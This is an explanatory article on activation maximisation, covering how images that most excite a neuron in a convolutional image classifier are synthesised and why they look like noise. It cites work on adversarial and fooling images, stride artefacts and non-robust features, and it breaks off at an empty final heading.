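# Activation maximisation: synthesising the images that most excite a neuron, and why they look distorted

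## Neurons, layers and preferred images

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying trained neural networks, chiefly those that classify images. A researcher picks one part of the network, such as a single neuron, and uses a computer to search for the input image that makes that part respond most strongly. The resulting image is evidence about what the part detects. Many researchers call this feature visualisation by optimisation. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the older name, activation maximisation, to a 2009 report by Erhan, Bengio and others.

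Images synthesised for the early layers of a network show edges and textures. Those for the outputs show recognisable objects, such as a dog or a vegetable, but in unnatural colours and often with parts repeated or scattered across the image.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is an array of numbers, H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour values at each pixel (normally three, for red, green and blue). A 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528 numbers. A convolutional neural network passes this array through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new array from the previous one, and the last layer outputs one score per class.

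The basic component is the filter, a small block of numbers called weights. A filter 7 pixels square has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value under it, sums the products and adds a constant. Usually it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the activation of one neuron. Moving the filter a pixel or two sideways and repeating the calculation gives the activation of the neighbouring neuron, and so on across the image. If a filter's weights are positive in the left half and equally negative in the right half, the halves cancel on an evenly lit patch. The activation is large where a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right, so this filter detects vertical edges.

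A channel consists of all the neurons that apply the same filter at different positions, and a layer holds many channels. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) uses layer_n[x, y, z] for the neuron at position (x, y) in channel z of layer n, and layer_n[:, :, z] for the whole channel. A "unit" is whatever a researcher chooses to maximise, whether a single neuron, a whole channel or an output class.

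Filters in the second layer take the channels of the first layer as input instead of the pixels, so a filter there can respond to an arrangement of edges, such as a corner. A program sets the weights during training by feeding the network labelled photographs and adjusting the weights slightly each time to raise the score of the correct class. Activation maximisation is done after training, and it changes the image while keeping the weights fixed.

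Some layers only shrink the array. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each small window of a channel, say 3 × 3 neurons, and discards the rest, so the exact position of a feature inside the window no longer matters. If the window moves two steps at a time, the channel's height and width halve.

A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the input image that can affect it. For a neuron in the first layer, this is the area under the filter, 7 × 7 pixels in the example. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, a 3 × 3 pooling window over that layer covers 11 × 11 pixels, and a further layer of 3 × 3 filters brings the receptive field to 19 × 19. Deep in the network, the receptive field covers the whole image.

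The output layer has one neuron per class. Its activation is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For a class i with logit a_i, the probability is

s_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1 get probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the second logit drops from 3 to 1, the probability of the leading class rises to 0.965, although its own logit has not moved. In the reading that *Feature Visualization* offers, a logit measures how much evidence the network has found for a class, and softmax converts the evidence for all the classes into how likely each one is.

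### ImageNet and the two networks

Most of the classic work on activation maximisation uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings in August 2014. The challenge was a yearly competition that used a subset of the collection with 1,000 classes, such as "bell pepper" and "volcano". Its organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and people checked the labels. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows other things too. No class contains another, but some are similar, such as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog".

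Two networks with these 1,000 outputs recur in the literature. CaffeNet, which Nguyen and colleagues use for most of their illustrations, is a version of AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that won the competition in 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives input from the entire previous layer.

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is the subject of *Feature Visualization*. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, introduced it as Google's entry for the 2014 competition. It has 22 layers with weights, yet 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet. Most of its depth comes from nine "Inception modules". Each module applies filters of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 side by side, along with a pooling step, and stacks the resulting channels into one array. The array gets smaller in height and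 width on the way up and gains channels:

| Stage of InceptionV1 | Height × width × channels |
|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 |
| Second convolution (after pooling) | 56 × 56 × 192 |
| Modules 3a and 3b | 28 × 28 × 256, then 480 |
| Modules 4a to 4e | 14 × 14 × 512, rising to 832 |
| Modules 5a and 5b | 7 × 7 × 832, then 1,024 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 × 1,024 |
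| Output logits | 1,000 |

Later work uses this scheme to name units, so "Layer mixed4a, unit 11" means channel 11 of module 4a. The largest receptive fields are already wider than the image by module 4b, and most of the network's modules come after that.

### Preferred stimuli in the cat

Neuroscientists call the input a neuron responds to best its preferred stimulus, and they were looking for such inputs long before anyone trained a network on photographs. The standard example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording together from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats in 1958. They worked in the laboratory of Stephen Kuffler, who had shown that cells in the retina respond to small spots of light or dark, so they tested cortical cells with spots too.

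For about a month, the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded from hardly responded. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) described a cell that they managed to hold for nine hours. They got nowhere for the first three or four. Then, as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projecting instrument, the cell fired in a rapid burst. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded to that line only within a narrow range of orientations. Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, relies on the lecture for the incident, but notes that Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, had reported the failure of the spots at the time.

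The preferred stimulus was not in the set the experimenters had prepared, and they would not have found it by showing more spots.

Hubel and Wiesel went on to distinguish two main types of cell. A "simple" cell has excitatory and inhibitory regions lying side by side, with straight parallel borders between them. Once the experimenter has mapped these regions, the map can be used to predict the best stimulus, which is a slit, bar or edge whose borders line up with theirs. Uniform light over the whole receptive field has no effect, and neither does a line at right angles to the best one. A "complex" cell responds to a line of the right orientation anywhere in its receptive field. Hubel proposed that it does so by collecting the output of many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. This arrangement resembles a filter followed by a pooling layer because the early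 designs that led to convolutional networks drew on this work.

For an artificial neuron in the first layer, the best stimulus can be read directly from the weights. The neuron's activation is a weighted sum w · x plus a constant, where w is the list of weights and x is the list of pixel values in the patch. Among all patches with the same overall contrast (the same length as vectors), the sum is largest when x is a positive multiple of w, so the preferred patch is a picture of the neuron's filter, w. A deeper neuron's activation depends on the pixels through several rounds of sums and cut-offs, so researchers have to search for the image that makes it large.

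### Searching photographs or making an image

There are two ways of looking. One is to search a collection of real images D for the member with the highest activation a(x). The other is to search all possible images, photographs or not:

x_real = argmax a(x) over x in D

x* = argmax a(x) over all H × W × C arrays

To search the collection, the researcher runs every image through the network, records how strongly the unit responds to each, and looks at the images with the strongest responses, commonly the top nine. These are the unit's dataset examples. Activation maximisation instead synthesises x*, typically by starting from random pixel values and repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the activation.

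Nguyen and colleagues list four weaknesses of searching through real images. One is that each neuron must be tested on a large collection of images. This is probably the least serious of the four, because running an image through the network once gives the activations of all its neurons, so the collection only has to be run once.

More seriously, the collection may not contain the informative image, just as Hubel and Wiesel's spots did not include the line that excited the neuron. With 256 brightness levels per colour, the number of possible images of 224 × 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits. Fourteen million photographs are a tiny, biased sample of these, because people photograph some arrangements of objects constantly and others never.

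Dataset examples also leave the cause of a response ambiguous. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a tree branch, either the bird or the branch could be responsible. More pictures may not help, because birds and branches tend to occur together. The survey describes a case from a network that writes captions. The researchers synthesised images to make it output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no bird. They then took a photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with an image editor. The caption still mentioned a bird. A search for photographs with that caption would presumably have returned mostly pictures of birds, and the role of the branches would have gone unnoticed.

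The last weakness is that a unit may respond to a great many photographs, which are hard to summarise in one description of what the unit detects. Looking only at the top nine makes this easier, but all nine may show one sort of thing when the unit also responds to others.

*Feature Visualization* also argues that synthesis helps separate causes from correlates, since optimising an image only to raise the activation gives no reason to include a branch that doesn't contribute to it. The article says dataset examples do some things better. They are varied, whereas a plain search tends to yield a single extreme image, and they cover the whole range of activations, showing what excites a unit mildly as well as what excites it most. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, the synthetic image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Further synthetic images, made to differ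 from one another, pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset photographs broadly agreed with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

So it helps to look at both the synthetic image and real images that excite the neuron. The synthetic image may not be more informative, since the human experiments in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found no substantial advantage for it over real images.

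One difficulty with synthesis is that the results look so strange. Nguyen and colleagues show several attempts to synthesise an image for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet. An unrestricted search over pixels produced an image that the network classified as a bell pepper but that a person could not recognise as anything. When researchers restricted the search to smoother or more natural-looking images, pieces of pepper appeared, often several scattered about the frame where one would expect a single whole pepper. Although CaffeNet learned this class only from photographs, no photograph looks like these images, even the ones that plainly contain peppers.

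## Running the search

Activation maximisation uses the same calculation that trains a network, but applies it to the pixels instead of the weights. The steps are:

1. Freeze the weights of the trained network.
2. Choose a target, which can be any quantity a(x) that depends on the image x and comes out as a single number.
3. Fill an image x_0 with random pixel values.
4. Run the image through the network and calculate the gradient ∂a/∂x, a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which a changes as that value changes.
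5. Change each pixel value by a small amount in proportion to its entry in the gradient.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the activation reaches a chosen level or stops rising much, or until a fixed number of steps has passed.

The aim is x* = argmax a(x), and each round of steps 4 and 5 applies the update rule

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

where ε is the step size. A pixel value with a positive gradient goes up and one with a negative gradient goes down. This is called gradient ascent.

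Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel value in one forward and one backward pass. Nudging each value separately to measure its effect would take 150,528 extra runs of the network for every step on a 224 × 224 image. Backpropagation starts at the target and works back to the pixels one layer at a time. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the rule for each kind of layer. At a convolution, the program applies the layer's filters again, flipped. Where the network replaced a negative total with zero, the gradient also becomes zero. At a max pooling layer, the whole gradient goes to the neuron that had the largest activation in its window.

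A search can fail to start if the target neuron's total is negative for the first random image, because its activation after the cut-off is then zero, and so is the gradient at every pixel. Maximising the total before the cut-off avoids this.

### Local maxima and when to stop

The gradient describes only how the activation changes close to the current image. Gradient ascent therefore stops at a local maximum, where every small change would lower the activation, even if a quite different image would score higher. Several layers of sums, cut-offs and pooling can give a(x) many such maxima. Researchers can repeat the search from other random images and keep the best result. If all the runs agree, that is some reassurance that they found the highest maximum, although they may all have reached a lower one that many starting images lead to.

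The search often doesn't reach even a local maximum. *Feature Visualization* reports that the images seem to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search is still progressing, but very slowly. A published image may therefore just be the result at the step where someone stopped the search.

There is no formula for the step size or the number of steps. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded to its image and how recognisable the image was, so running the search for longer raises the activation without necessarily making the picture clearer. Human taste also affects the result, because different settings can give different pictures for the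 same neuron and the researcher publishes the most recognisable one.

### An edge filter worked by hand

The search can be worked out on paper for a single first-layer filter. For example, a 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges in a grey image can have each row equal to (−1, 0, 1) and no added constant. Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The activation is the sum of the patch's right column minus the sum of its left column. The gradient equals the filter, so it is −1 for each pixel on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Because the gradient is the same for every patch, the search can't get stuck on a local maximum.

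With a step size of 0.1, each step darkens the left column by 0.1 and brightens the right column by 0.1, until the pixels reach their limits. From one random start, the search goes like this:

| Stage | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.1 |
| After 1 step | 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |
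| After 3 steps | 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.0, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.7 |
| After 7 steps | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 |

The final patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, and it scores 3, the highest possible score. (The starting activation is negative, so a search on the value after the cut-off would never have left the first row of the table.)

The middle column's gradient is zero, so the search leaves its starting noise unchanged. A different random start would leave different values there, and infinitely many patches score 3. The bright pixel in the centre has no effect on the filter's output, but someone who saw only the final patch might think the filter responds to it.

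Without limits on the pixels, there is no best patch, because doubling the contrast doubles the score. Another way to set a limit is to fix the patch's length as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The filter has six weights of size 1, so its length is √6. Among patches of length 1, the best is the filter divided by √6, which scores √6, or about 2.45. Its rows are about (−0.41, 0, 0.41), where a negative value means darker than average. The middle column is now zero because any other value would use up some of the allowed length without adding to the score.

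The two limits lead to different results even apart from the middle column. If the patch from the first search has a black middle column and is then shrunk to length 1, it scores only 1.73, because its left column can't go below black and the three negative weights therefore contribute nothing.

### Digits and small patches

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method with a fixed length of this kind. They looked for

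x* = argmax a(x) over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the length of the image and ρ is the average length of the images in the dataset. After each step, they rescaled the image to length ρ. They took a(x) to be the neuron's weighted total, before the function that squashes it into the range 0 to 1.

The networks had three hidden layers and learned without labels, by modelling or reconstructing their inputs. Some learned from 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and others from 100,000 patches of natural images, 12 pixels square. For neurons in the second layer, the search produced gratings and corners. For some third-layer neurons in the digit networks, it produced shapes that resembled digits.

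To see how much the starting image mattered, Erhan and colleagues ran each search from nine random images. Most of the runs for a given neuron ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They called this surprising, since the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. They also tested each neuron's pattern on the other neurons and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own neurons.

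When Erhan and colleagues moved to patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on a single answer. They suggested that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are relatively simple to model. Their nine matching runs are therefore not good evidence that a search on a full photograph will find the global maximum. On later networks, different random starts do often give similar images, according to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. This makes the results repeatable, but it is a problem when a neuron responds to several kinds of image and every run finds the same one.

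### Choosing the target

Researchers can put nearly any quantity in the place of a(x), as long as they can calculate its gradient. The usual choices are these:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Single neuron | layer_n[x, y, z] |
| Channel | layer_n[:, :, z], added up over all positions |
| Whole layer | the sum of the squares of all activations in layer_n |
| Direction | v · f(x), a weighted sum of the layer's activations f(x) |
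| Class logit | a_i |
| Class probability | s_i |

If the target is a single neuron, only the pixels in its receptive field change, and the rest of the image keeps its starting noise, like the middle column of the edge patch. A channel has neurons all over the image, so its pattern can appear anywhere, often many times. *Feature Visualization* uses channels for most of its images. This makes sense for finding out what a filter detects, since the neurons in a channel differ only in position.

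The whole-layer target, which produced the DeepDream pictures, is less specific. The gradient of a squared activation a² is 2a · ∂a/∂x, so the neurons that already respond most strongly have the most influence on the next step. The search therefore exaggerates features the layer already detects in the image. The resulting picture reflects the layer as a whole and reveals very little about any one channel.

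A direction generalises a single neuron. The activations of a layer form a vector, so each neuron is one axis of the space of possible vectors, and a combination of neurons is some other direction in it. *Feature Visualization* adds a neuron for "black and white" to one for "mosaic", and the search produces a black-and-white mosaic. But when Nguyen and colleagues added the activations of two output neurons, the object for the neuron that was easier to excite often dominated the image and the other object disappeared. They had to subtract a penalty for the difference between the two activations to get both objects into the picture.

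Another solution is to ask for the right proportions. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, maximise

(f(x) · v) / ‖f(x)‖

where v is a direction of length 1. Dividing by the length of the activation vector stops the search from scoring well just by making everything large. Suppose the direction gives two neurons equal weight. Activations of (10, 0) have a weighted sum of 7.1 and activations of (3, 3) only 4.2, so the plain sum favours an image that excites just one of the neurons. After the division the scores are 0.71 and 1, and the balanced image wins.

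They used this target to check what a classifier had learned. For each of 148 concepts, such as "car", they trained a simple classifier on the activations of ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet network, to separate photographs with the object from photographs without it. The classifier's weights gave the direction. The synthetic image for "car" appeared to show vegetation and stretches of road. They then trained a second direction on car-free photographs that the first classifier had labelled as containing cars, and its image showed similar scenery. When they removed the shared component from the first direction, the scenery became much less prominent. Accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem, since classifiers trained only on such mistakes still averaged 74% across the concepts, against 81% for the ordinary ones.

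### Class scores on ImageNet

To synthesise an image for an output class, the search can maximise either the class's logit or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply the method to ImageNet classifiers, chose the logit. Their network resembled AlexNet and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so they knew in advance which output neuron represented which class. Earlier researchers working with networks trained without labels had needed a separate set of labelled images to find this out.

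They maximised

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit of class c for image I, and the second term is a penalty on the squared length of the image, with a weight λ. For the edge filter, this penalty gives w/(2λ), which is once again a multiple of the filter w. They started from an image of zeros instead of random values. The network had learned from photographs with the average training image subtracted, so zero stood for that average, and they added it back at the end. The images they obtained combined several aspects of a class's appearance in one frame.

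Simonyan and colleagues chose not to maximise the class probability because the search can raise it without making the image look more like the class. In the three-class example from the first section, the leading class became more probable only because a rival's logit fell. They also tried maximising the probability, reported that the results "were not visually prominent", and took this as confirmation. Later surveys give the same explanation, including *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018).

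### Why the probability works badly

The derivatives show what each target does. For class i they are:

- logit: ∂a_i/∂x
- log-softmax: ∂(log s_i)/∂x = ∂a_i/∂x − Σ_j s_j · ∂a_j/∂x
- softmax: ∂s_i/∂x = s_i · (∂a_i/∂x − Σ_j s_j · ∂a_j/∂x)

The second formula follows from log s_i = a_i − log Σ_j exp(a_j), and the third is the second multiplied by s_i. Both contain a sum over all the classes, which suppresses the target's rivals. If the three logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the target is the last class, the log-softmax gradient gives the target's logit a weight of 0.984, the first logit −0.867 and the second −0.117. So half of the total absolute weight goes to making the other classes less likely.

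Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, suspect a different cause, the factor s_i at the front of the softmax derivative. In the example s_i is 0.016, so all three weights shrink to less than a sixtieth of their size. If a random image gives 1,000 classes about equal probabilities, the factor is about 0.001, and the search hardly moves. A larger step size would help at first, but s_i can grow a thousandfold during the search, and the steps would then be far too big. The derivative of log-softmax doesn't have this factor, and they report that log-softmax worked well in their experiments.

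They also had a theoretical reason to prefer it. To find an image that is both likely in general and likely to belong to class c, one maximises p(x) · p(c|x), or equivalently its logarithm, log p(x) + log p(c|x). A classifier's softmax output estimates p(c|x), so the second term is the log-softmax.

For any given image, the softmax and log-softmax gradients point in exactly the same direction, so if suppressing rival classes were enough to ruin the images, log-softmax should ruin them too. This is a good argument for blaming the optimisation. But *Feature Visualization*, which mentions both explanations, reports that an equivalent trick to avoid the softmax did no better than the raw probabilities. The optimiser may have contributed to this result, because one that rescales every gradient to a standard length would take the same steps for softmax and log-softmax, so switching between them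 couldn't help.

The two sets of results also come from different kinds of search. Nguyen and colleagues searched through the inputs of a second network that generates fairly realistic images, and *Feature Visualization* also describes the probability as a reasonable target when the search is restricted this strongly. Their success doesn't settle why the probability fails when the search can change each pixel freely. The logit is the safer choice for those searches, whichever explanation is right.

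### The hartebeest and the impala

Maximising a class's logit ignores the other classes, so the resulting image may raise another logit just as much, or even more. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of "hartebeest". Maximising this output is likely to produce an image that also strongly excites "impala", because the two antelopes look alike. The image may fairly represent what counts as evidence for a hartebeest, but it doesn't show which features the network uses to distinguish a hartebeest from an impala.

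In their generator-based experiments of 2016, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the images for many pairs of outputs were very similar. They compared four such pairs with the training photographs that most excited the same outputs, and found that the photographs were similar too. On a close look, impalas had longer horns and yellower skin in both sets, while Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. So the resemblance seems to come mostly from the classes themselves.

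Maximising a class's softmax probability can bring out what distinguishes it from similar classes, because the probability also rises when rival logits fall. Suppose an image currently gets 0.39 for "hartebeest", 0.60 for "impala" and 0.01 for everything else. The log-softmax gradient for "hartebeest" then has a weight of 0.61 on the hartebeest logit and −0.60 on the impala logit. A feature that raises both equally, such as a brown flank, has almost no net effect, so the search favours features that raise the hartebeest logit more than the impala logit. Maximising the hartebeest logit minus the impala logit does this more directly.

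When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the probability for their pairs of similar classes, they got distinctive patterns, for instance between the two elephants. They described the result as preliminary, did not publish the images, and could not yet fully interpret the patterns.

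## Why an unconstrained search produces noise

Nguyen and colleagues show an unrestricted search for "bell pepper" producing coloured static, full of high-frequency patterns (rapid changes from one pixel to the next). Searches on hidden neurons produce similar images. *Feature Visualization* reports that a long search tends to bring out some of what the neuron really detects, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

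The search has worked as an optimisation, because the activation is high. We still need to explain why static excites a unit trained only on photographs.

### Adversarial images and fooling images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. For an image x and a target label l, they wanted the shortest r with

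f(x + r) = l, and every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

where f gives the network's label for an image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is small when the network favours label l, and the weight c sets how much the size of the change counts.

Small changes made AlexNet label photographs of other things "ostrich". These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels and hard to see. Random noise did far less damage. On one digit classifier, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.063 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly.

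Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement to stay close to a photograph. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It stores the best image so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, randomly alters one of the stored images, and keeps the altered version for any class where it scores higher than the current best. They ran it on a version of AlexNet, sometimes altering pixel values separately and sometimes altering a small formula that computes a pixel's colour from its position, which favours stripes, symmetry and repetition.

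| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| Evolved from formulas, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Photographs the network classified correctly | 86.7% |
| Photographs the network misclassified | 33.7% |

Even when it altered pixels individually, evolution found static that scored at least 99% for 45 of the classes. The images generated from formulas looked like abstract designs, although some contained a hint of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the class probability, starting from the average training image plus a little noise. This produced mostly unrecognisable images with confidence scores that reached 99.99%. They called all such pictures fooling images.

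One explanation is that a classifier estimates p(c|x), the probability of a class given an image, but not p(x), how likely the image itself is. Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to one even when the input is random noise. Training determines the class scores near the training photographs, but the region assigned to "bell pepper" can include images far from any picture of a pepper.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" describes an attempt to prevent this by training a new network with a 1,001st class made up of 9,000 fooling images. The network's median confidence in newly evolved formula images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But it had partly learned to detect the style of formula images, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made from such formulas into the fooling class. With handwritten digits, evolution still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining.

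Without p(x), nothing rules out static, but that doesn't explain why static scores so highly or why a search starting from noise finds it so easily.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single weighted sum is enough to cause the problem if it has many inputs. Suppose a score is w · x and no pixel value may change by more than ε. The best change raises a pixel value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score rises by

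ε · m · n

A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by one brightness level, 1/255, the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If two classes each have a probability of 50%, adding 5.9 to one logit raises that class to 99.7%. The output of a single filter with 147 weights of the same size would rise by only 0.006.

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is √n · m · ε = 388 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. Choosing the right signs is 388 times as effective as choosing them at random, and this ratio is √n whatever the size of the weights. This difference explains why noise had so little effect on how the digits were classified, and why testing a network on noisy photographs wouldn't reveal the problem.

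Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum, because its neurons compute weighted sums and their cut-offs leave positive totals unchanged. They tested this by changing every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. An imperceptible step of 0.007 changed the label GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

Later layers can also enlarge a change. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can enlarge a change in its input. The limits run from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000. As they pointed out, this is only an upper limit. One small change is unlikely to be the worst case for every layer at once.

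With so many inputs, a search that starts from noise can succeed while the image is still close to noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier. For 98.35% of the images, it assigned some digit a confidence above 50%, and its confidence in those cases averaged 92.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one gradient step from random noise produced the class they wanted 75.3% of the time on average. They warned that the success rate may be lower with more classes, which fits the low median for pixel-by-pixel evolution on ImageNet.

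The static is fine-grained because the gradient changes sharply from one pixel to the next. If neighbouring pixels usually had gradients of the same sign, the search would produce broad patches of colour. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the fine grain, because a smooth picture of a pepper also has 150,528 values.

### Grids from strides and pooling

Part of the noise comes from the network's design. When a filter moves more than one pixel at a time, some pixels lie under more filter positions than others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the checkerboard patterns this uneven overlap causes in networks that generate images, and points out that backpropagation through a convolutional layer also involves deconvolution.

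A filter three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two of these windows, while pixel 4 falls in only one. If every window passes back the same gradient through equal weights, pixels 3 and 5 receive twice as much as pixel 4. In two dimensions, pixels where windows overlap both horizontally and vertically receive four times as much as pixels in a single window, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

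The overlap is uneven whenever the filter's width isn't a multiple of the step. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide that move four pixels at a time. Along a row, three of every four pixels therefore lie under three filter positions and the fourth lies under two. Over the whole image, a pixel receives nine, six or four contributions, in a grid that repeats every four pixels. Training could in principle find weights that even this out, but Odena and colleagues found that this is difficult to do completely in image-generating networks.

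Pixels under more filter positions can have more influence on the output, so the grid isn't an error in the calculation. A search that follows the gradient changes those pixels most, so the grid builds up in the image.

Max pooling adds a less regular pattern. Only one neuron in each window receives gradient, and its position in the window varies, so the gradient reaches scattered spots in the layer below. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the disorganised high-frequency noise they saw alongside the checkerboards.

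They had two pieces of evidence for the effect of strides. DeepDream images had severe artefacts when the network stayed at a fixed position over the image, and milder ones when it moved at each step, so that the grid fell on different pixels. They also trained image generators using the gradients of a second network that scored the results. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the second network's first layer moved two pixels at a time, but only a very mild one when that layer was ordinary. This is good evidence because they changed the stride directly, although it comes from training a generator and not from a search over pixels.

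*Feature Visualization* says that strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation, but that nobody fully understands the rest. They can't be the whole explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a plain weighted sum, with no strides or pooling, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging change to its inputs raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet looked unrelated to either digit.

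### Patterns that predict the label

The static may also contain patterns that help to classify real photographs, even though people can't recognise them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed this as an explanation of adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

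E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over labelled images. It is robust if this average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two, because both raise accuracy.

To find out whether non-robust features exist in real photographs, they ran this experiment:

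1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until a standard network classifies the photograph as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network only on photographs altered and relabelled in this way.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, every label in the training set looks wrong. The new networks still learned a good deal about the real classes. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet with fewer classes, was:

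| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog image is labelled "cat", a network that relies on the visible dog will classify real dogs as cats and do worse than chance. An accuracy of 43.7% on ten classes must therefore come from the slight changes. In the random version, some of the accuracy could come from traces of visible features in those changes, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found a small such effect.

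They also analysed a simple mathematical case that suggests why such patterns get so much weight. Two classes form clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with the same spread. If the features vary independently, the best classifier gives each feature a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one feature is the brightness of a broad area, with mean 1 and variance 1, and another is a faint fine pattern, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both means are one standard deviation from zero, so the features predict the class equally well, but their weights are 1 and 10. Gradient ascent therefore changes the fine pattern ten times as fast as the brightness, although the difference between the classes is only a tenth as large in the fine pattern.

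Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so fine patterns have little variance. That is probably one reason why the static is fine-grained, though Ilyas and colleagues didn't test this explanation on synthesised class images. Their relabelling experiment made tiny changes to real photographs, whereas the bell pepper static is very different from a photograph. The experiment shows that networks can learn from patterns people don't notice, but not how much of the static consists of those patterns.

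### The same search on robust networks

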